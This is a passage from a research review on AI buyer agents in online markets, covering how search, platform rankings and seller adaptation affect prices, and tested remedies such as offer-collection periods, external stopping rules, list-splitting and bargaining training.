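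More informative search can backfire if the market records only whether a seller passed or failed. Suppose a good caterer can meet 80% of customers' dietary needs and a poor one 40%, and both are free on half of all dates. If agents check only diet, the good caterer fails 20% of inspections and the poor one 60%. If agents also check the date, the failure rates rise to 60% and 80%. A failure is then weaker evidence about which caterer is better, and because the good caterer fails three times as often as before, later buyers may give up on it too soon.

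Recording the result of each check avoids that confusion. In simulations with 15 sellers and 5,000 buyers, agents made all five possible checks before buying. When the market recorded every check, an average of 13.3 sellers remained worth inspecting and buyers' estimated welfare was 0.92. When it recorded only an overall pass or fail, those figures fell to 6.7 and 0.76. Even with only pass-or-fail records, more informative search raised welfare in the main simulation. The theoretical result shows that harm is possible, but not that it is typical.

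More informative search can also weaken price competition, even when the market records every check. Suppose a shallow inspection finds that each of three caterers suits 80% of customers. When one caterer suits a customer, there is a 4% chance that neither of the others does. If a deeper inspection lowers the share of customers each caterer suits to 40%, that chance rises to 36%. Customers avoid more bad purchases, but caterers have less reason to keep prices down. Lucier and colleagues show that the harm from weaker price competition can outweigh the benefit of avoiding bad purchases.

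Even an agent that always picks the best product can lead to higher prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models shoppers who underweight differences in quality, which limits what sellers of better products can charge. An agent that values quality correctly removes that limit. In some product ranges, prices then rise even though the agent also gives shoppers access to an extra product.

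### When a platform sells the top places

A platform controls which products an agent sees first, and it can profit from agents that favour the top of a list. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates a platform and six sellers that learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. The platform decides how much sellers' payments affect the ranking and which products get badges. Sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressive to make their descriptions.

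When only the platform learned, consumer surplus fell by 27.0% compared with a market that had honest descriptions and rankings based on quality. When only the sellers learned, surplus rose by 9.6%, because sellers of better products earned more per sale and could spend more on promoting them. When both learned, surplus fell by 37.1%, more than the 17.4% fall given by adding the two separate effects. The platform and sellers did not have to communicate, since each profited separately from the agent's biases.

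These estimates depend heavily on the assumed biases. The simulated buyer is a formula, not an LLM. It gives each product a score, and a higher score makes a purchase more likely.

| Feature | Points added to the score |
|---|---|
| One of the top three places | 0.90 |
| First place, in addition | 0.40 |
| Last place | 0.15 |
| Platform badge | 1.20 |
| "Sponsored" label | −0.35 |
| Each of three levels of persuasive description | 0.50, or less in places with low visibility |
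| A decoy that makes the product look better | 0.40 |

Price and quality matter much less than position in the simulation. Before any bonuses, the best product scores only 0.054 points more than the worst, while first place adds 1.30. The paper bases its position bonuses partly on tests of 2025 models, which chose from the top half of a page 77% of the time. When the simulated agent considered only quality and price, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

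The simulation also keeps prices fixed, so it leaves out the price increases in Diamond's and Varian's models. Its agent sees every product at once, so it tests the effect of list position rather than of first offers.

Buyers can sometimes benefit when sellers pay for their attention. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (Candelas, Immorlica and Lucier, 2026) studies sellers that offer to cover some of a buyer's inspection cost. Sellers that are more likely to suit the buyer offer at least as much as the others, so it makes sense for the buyer to inspect the sellers with the highest offers first.

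A seller's willingness to pay for inspections indicates fit because the buyer checks fit before buying. Suppose a sale earns $10 and a seller pays $1 for each inspection. A seller that fits 60% of buyers gains $5 per inspection on average, while one that fits 5% loses 50 cents. If agents bought without checking, both sellers would gain $9, so their willingness to pay would not indicate fit.

### Sellers that adapt

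Huang and Xiao's *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) describes a simulated car-rental market in which LLM sellers adapt. The experiment concerns hidden fees, so it doesn't test how sellers respond to first-offer acceptance. Six sellers charge a daily rate and two extra fees, one for a pre-selected add-on that an assistant can cancel online. Half of the 200 renters receive an assistant.

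When sellers couldn't change their terms, assistants with permission to cancel saved $13.70 per renter per day. Once sellers could adapt, the saving fell to $8.70. Sellers reduced their fees but raised the daily rate by $4.40. About $3.70 of the remaining saving came from making sure the renter got a car.

Renters without assistants could have ended up paying more. In Varian's model, careful buyers help others by making it risky to charge high prices. But when careful buyers avoid a fee that others still pay, sellers may raise the basic price for everyone. A version of the market with fixed rules in place of LLMs predicted that renters without assistants would pay $3.60 a day more as a result. In the LLM market, the estimated increase was 38 cents, with a margin of error of 94 cents, so there was no detectable effect.

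The sellers' behaviour also depended on which LLM they used. After assistants arrived, the original sellers charged no extra fees about 19% of the time. When Huang and Xiao gave the sellers a different model and left the renters and assistants unchanged, that figure rose to 87%.

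## What makes buyer agents search longer and compare better?

Nobody appears to have tested a remedy for first-offer acceptance itself, but researchers have tested remedies for related faults, such as stopping too early, comparing long lists badly and conceding too soon in bargaining. Some of these remedies could work in a market like Magentic Marketplace, but none fixes all of the agents' mistakes.

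### Holding offers until several have arrived

The most direct remedy would be for the marketplace to hold sellers' offers for a fixed period and then deliver them together. If three sellers reply after three, five and eight seconds, a ten-second hold would give the buyer agent all three offers at once. The second seller would gain nothing by cutting its reply time from five seconds to two.

In the earlier market where all prices from $10 to $20 are equally likely, a single offer averages $15 and the cheapest of three averages $12.50. Waiting for three offers therefore saves $2.50 on average, so it is worthwhile if the buyer loses less than that from the delay. A buyer loses almost nothing by waiting ten seconds to order dinner, but waiting three days to hire a plumber for a leaking ceiling can lead to far more than $2.50 in water damage.

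The best length for the period depends on how far apart the offers arrive. The third offer saves the buyer 83 cents on average. If it arrives an hour after the second, and an hour's delay costs the buyer $1, the period should end after two offers.

A fixed period also wastes time when the first offer is already $10.05. The market could let agents accept very cheap offers early, but sellers with low prices would then have a reason to compete on speed again.

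The rule might save buyers more than $2.50 once sellers adjust. In Varian's model, prices fall as more buyers compare, and a collection period would give more agents multiple offers to compare. But the rule can't help an agent that has written to only one seller. An agent could also accept whichever offer is listed first, so the market should list offers by price or in random order.

No published study appears to have tested a collection period with LLM buyers. Bansal and colleagues conclude that small changes to a market's protocol can meaningfully change outcomes, but they did not test this one.

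The closest evidence comes from agents that choose how long to wait. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes a simulated market in which buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices. Agents using the larger Gemini model traded when the gap between bid and asking price was about 50 cents on average, while those using the larger GPT model mostly waited until the gap had almost closed. Agents that waited risked the round ending before they had traded. A compulsory waiting period would presumably affect some models much more than others.

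### A stopping rule outside the model

The harness could also control when the agent may stop. Suppose another quote costs 5 cents and the agent tries to pay $15 in the $10 to $20 market. The harness could calculate that one more quote would save $1.25 on average, block the payment and tell the agent to keep looking. It would need an estimate of the spread of prices, which it could update after each quote.

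A model doesn't always act on its own judgement, which is one reason to put the rule outside the model. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested agents with a broken search tool, and the agents called its results useless but mostly kept searching.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, tested an outside rule on a different decision, which is how many tools to give an agent before it starts a task. A tool might look up a customer's order or a product's details. An LLM first scores each tool by how necessary it seems, and a small statistical program then works down the ranking and decides where to stop. Each choice earns

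payoff = 1 if the agent has every tool it needs, otherwise 0, minus λ × the total cost of the tools

where λ sets how heavily costs count. Suppose λ is 0.12, every tool costs 1, and a task needs the top four tools in the ranking. Stopping after three gives a payoff of −0.36, stopping after four gives 0.52, and stopping after five gives 0.40. Stopping one tool too early therefore loses 0.88, while stopping one too late loses only 0.12.

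Feng and colleagues trained the program on past tasks, weighting each mistake by the payoff it would lose. Their main test used 67 customer-service tasks for an online shop, with seven tools available. The table shows the results when all tools cost the same and λ was 0.12.

| How the number of tools was set | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The LLM chose its own tools | 0.024 |
| Five tools for every task, the best fixed number | 0.300 |
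| Every tool above a set score | 0.376 |
| Trained stopping program | 0.400 |
| Perfect cut-off, knowing what each task needs | 0.513 |

The LLM, Alibaba's qwen-plus, did badly when it chose tools itself, even though it was given the costs and the value of λ. It picked all the necessary tools in only 39% of tasks. Its payoff implies that it took about three tools per task, when the tasks needed 3.7 on average. That payoff was barely above the zero it would have scored by taking no tools. When some tools cost more than others, the LLM's average payoff fell to −0.121, compared with 0.331 for the trained program.

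This comparison used a single, untuned prompt, so a better prompt or a stronger model might have done better. The trained program's lead over a simple score threshold was too small to rule out chance in this setting. The lead was clearer when tools differed in cost and costs counted more heavily.

Feng and colleagues also had an agent carry out the tasks. It succeeded in 67% of them with the tools the program selected (4.4 on average) and in 58% with all seven. That difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared when a different model played the customer. Removing one necessary tool cut success from 67% to 24%.

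The program takes little compute to run, but training it requires reliable records of which tools past tasks needed. It kept its advantage when about 5% of those records were wrong, but performed worse than the alternative when 10% were wrong.

The study supports taking the stopping decision away from the model, but its rule would not suit price quotes because it fixes the number of tools before the agent has seen any results. Stigler's fixed number of quotes has the same weakness. Feng and colleagues leave result-dependent rules for future work.

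A missing tool can also ruin a task, while a missing quote usually costs a dollar or two. The rule is better suited to the checks an agent makes on one seller. If Alice needs outdoor seating and live music, an agent that confirms only the seating can't tell whether the restaurant fits. A similar program could learn which facts an agent must check before the harness lets it pay.

### Comparing a long list in pieces

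Language models become less accurate as lists grow, so an agent that collects more offers may compare them less well. Lin and colleagues tested two ways of breaking up the comparison.

One method divides the candidates into small groups. The model picks one candidate from each group, the winners form new groups, and the process repeats until one is left. The other method shows the model the whole list several times in different random orders. If the model picks the same candidate each time, that candidate is the answer. Otherwise, the model chooses among the candidates it picked.

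In the main results, each method raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points with 160 candidates on both the passage and diagnosis tasks. The table gives a more detailed comparison for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on the passage task.

| Method | Correct with 160 candidates | Model calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list once | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Shuffled orders | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 |
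| Small groups | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 |

The small groups needed more calls but less time because the computer could process many groups at once. Groups of five would take 42 calls (32 in the first round, then seven, two and one), while groups of 20 would take only nine. Groups of 10 or 20 were also more accurate than smaller ones.

The size of the gain from shuffling is uncertain. When Lin and colleagues repeated the method with five sets of random orders, it averaged 54.4% with 160 candidates, which is lower than the table's figure for reading the list once. They report both results but don't explain the discrepancy.

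Neither method stopped accuracy from falling as lists grew. With small groups, a right answer that loses in the first round can't return, and this happened more often with longer lists. Shuffling kept the right answer in contention more often, but usually along with other candidates, so accuracy depended heavily on the final choice. Additional shuffles helped less and sometimes made the results slightly worse.

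Step-by-step reasoning didn't stop the decline either, and it did little to restore the right answer's lead over the other candidates or reduce the preference for early ones.

Alice's agent could split a list of 100 restaurants into ten groups, choose the best from each, and then compare the ten winners, using 11 calls in all. But it might drop the right restaurant in the first round because the description didn't mention live music. The agent could reduce this risk by asking about missing information and rejecting only restaurants that clearly lack something Alice needs.

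Once the agent has the facts, it may not need a language model to compare them. A few lines of code can remove every restaurant that fails a requirement and sort the rest by price. Language models are more useful for reading messages and menus, and for handling preferences that are hard to put in a table.

Another option is to shorten the list before the agent sees it. Agents in Magentic Marketplace did better when they started with the three best matches. This approach depends on a search engine that can identify those matches, and it gives whoever runs it more influence over the purchase.

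### Feedback and training for bargaining

Changing the model's behaviour could help it hold out for a better deal. Oh and colleagues prompted LLM buyers to use a scoring system called MERIT while bargaining. It measures how much of the possible gain the buyer keeps, how far the buyer brings down the seller's opening price, and how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted. The researchers weighted these three measures using the preferences of 180 people who compared negotiations.

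Suppose a camera costs the seller $400, the seller asks $550, and the buyer would pay at most $500. A deal at $450 gives the buyer half of the possible $100 gain and removes two-thirds of the seller's $150 markup. If it is the right camera, the score is about 2.2 out of 3. The buyer agent doesn't know the seller's cost and has to estimate it from the seller's concessions.

With one product for sale and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the seller, this feedback raised GPT-5.1's average score from 1.85 to 2.03 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.46 to 1.78. Across six buyer models, the average rose from 1.58 to 1.75, while the share of negotiations that ended in a deal stayed at about 96%. A prompt that explains the measure used in the test should raise scores somewhat, but Oh and colleagues say that prices and profits also improved for the buyer.

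They also tested a fixed schedule that raised the buyer's bids from 50% to 100% of its budget. Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher with the schedule than with the feedback, but it reached a deal only 67% of the time, and the six models averaged 36%. A rule outside the model can therefore do harm if it doesn't adjust to the other side's behavior.

Oh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, training it further on negotiations that people had preferred, with mixed results. Its score barely changed when one product was for sale, from 1.325 to 1.332. With several products, its score rose from 0.99 to 1.46, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 65% to 93%.

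Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that a second round of training can undo the effects of the first. They trained two small Qwen3 models to bargain when neither side knows the other's limit. The models first imitated negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, then practised against GPT-4.1 using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The table shows the smaller model's average share of the possible gain as a buyer, counting only completed deals.

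| Stage of training | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 11.2% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 11.6% |

Imitation also raised this buyer's rate of completed deals with GPT-4.1 from 53.5% to 69.8%. If failed negotiations count as zero, its share of the possible gain rose from about 12% to 28%. The buyer had never faced o3-mini in training, so its improvement against that model suggests that it had learned more than how to beat one opponent. But imitation also made the larger model walk away from more deals that would have benefited both sides.

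Bergemann and colleagues attribute the later reversal to the reward. Any deal within the buyer's limit earned a reward for the buyer's gain, while walking away and paying over the limit both earned nothing. The reward therefore did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad purchase. A buyer with a $15 limit would get the same reward for refusing a $16 offer as for accepting it and losing a dollar. They propose a penalty for deals that exceed the limit, but have not tested it.

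A buyer that can try other sellers also needs a training reward that covers more than one negotiation. Suppose it values an item at $20 and holds a $19 quote in the $10 to $20 market. Accepting would gain it $1, but getting another quote would lower the price by $4.05 on average. A reward based on one negotiation gives the buyer no credit for leaving to get that quote. In both studies the buyer bargained with only one seller at a time, so neither shows that training makes agents approach more sellers.

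In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, a seller trained with reinforcement learning tried all three buyers before settling with one. This suggests that reinforcement learning might also teach a buyer agent to test several sellers, but the training market would need to include more than one.

### Clearer instructions

The principal can sometimes help by giving the agent a precise goal. In Tool-Lab, when information carried a charge, models found the best buy much more often if they were told that the goal was the lowest price per unit of weight. But the buyer agents in Magentic Marketplace were told to find the lowest price among businesses that met every requirement, and they still usually took the first offer.

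Buyer agents may do better when users specify how to search as well as the goal. Alice could tell her agent to get offers from three suitable restaurants and wait up to ten minutes for them. This may take longer, and some of the effort is wasted if the first offer is excellent.

Bargaining advice in a prompt does not guarantee good bargaining. In a separate test by Bergemann and colleagues, five leading models from 2025 or earlier all had instructions on ambitious opening offers, gradual concessions and walking away. As buyers, their average share of the possible gain still ranged from 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 47% for OpenAI's o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest but completed the fewest deals.

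The agents that Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested tended to settle early when they had generous budgets, so Alice could give her agent a limit below the most she would pay and ask it to check with her before going higher.

### Approval before payment

Bansal and colleagues suggest keeping people in control of critical actions, particularly in high-stakes purchases, and giving agents more freedom as they prove trustworthy. They did not test whether human approval improves the results.

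Asking the principal for approval could prevent many unsuitable purchases, even if the principal sees only one option. The earlier agent always pays $20 and buys an unsuitable meal one time in four, which leaves Alice an average surplus of $10. If she rejects every unsuitable meal and the agent then buys nothing, the average rises to $15. Two minutes of checking would cost her 50 cents if her time is worth $15 an hour, so she would be $4.50 better off.

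Alice needs to see the evidence to catch these mistakes. "Meets all your requirements" only repeats the agent's judgement, whereas the restaurant's own statement that it has live music tonight would let her check that requirement herself.

A single option is much less useful for judging the price. If the agent shows Alice only a suitable $20 meal, she can decide whether it is worth $20 to her, but she can't see that another restaurant charges $16. She would probably approve it, much as people in Anthropic's experiment rated the weaker agent's deals as fair.

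A better approval screen would show several suitable offers side by side, along with the number of restaurants that had not yet replied. If the offers included the $16 meal, Alice would save $4 on each purchase she approved. If the agent had contacted only one restaurant, the screen should show this, and Alice could send the agent back to look for more.

The harness could also use the time Alice takes to respond. If she doesn't look at her phone for ten minutes, it can keep collecting offers and update the screen before she decides. This wouldn't require any change to the market's rules, but it would work only if the first offer doesn't expire while she is away.
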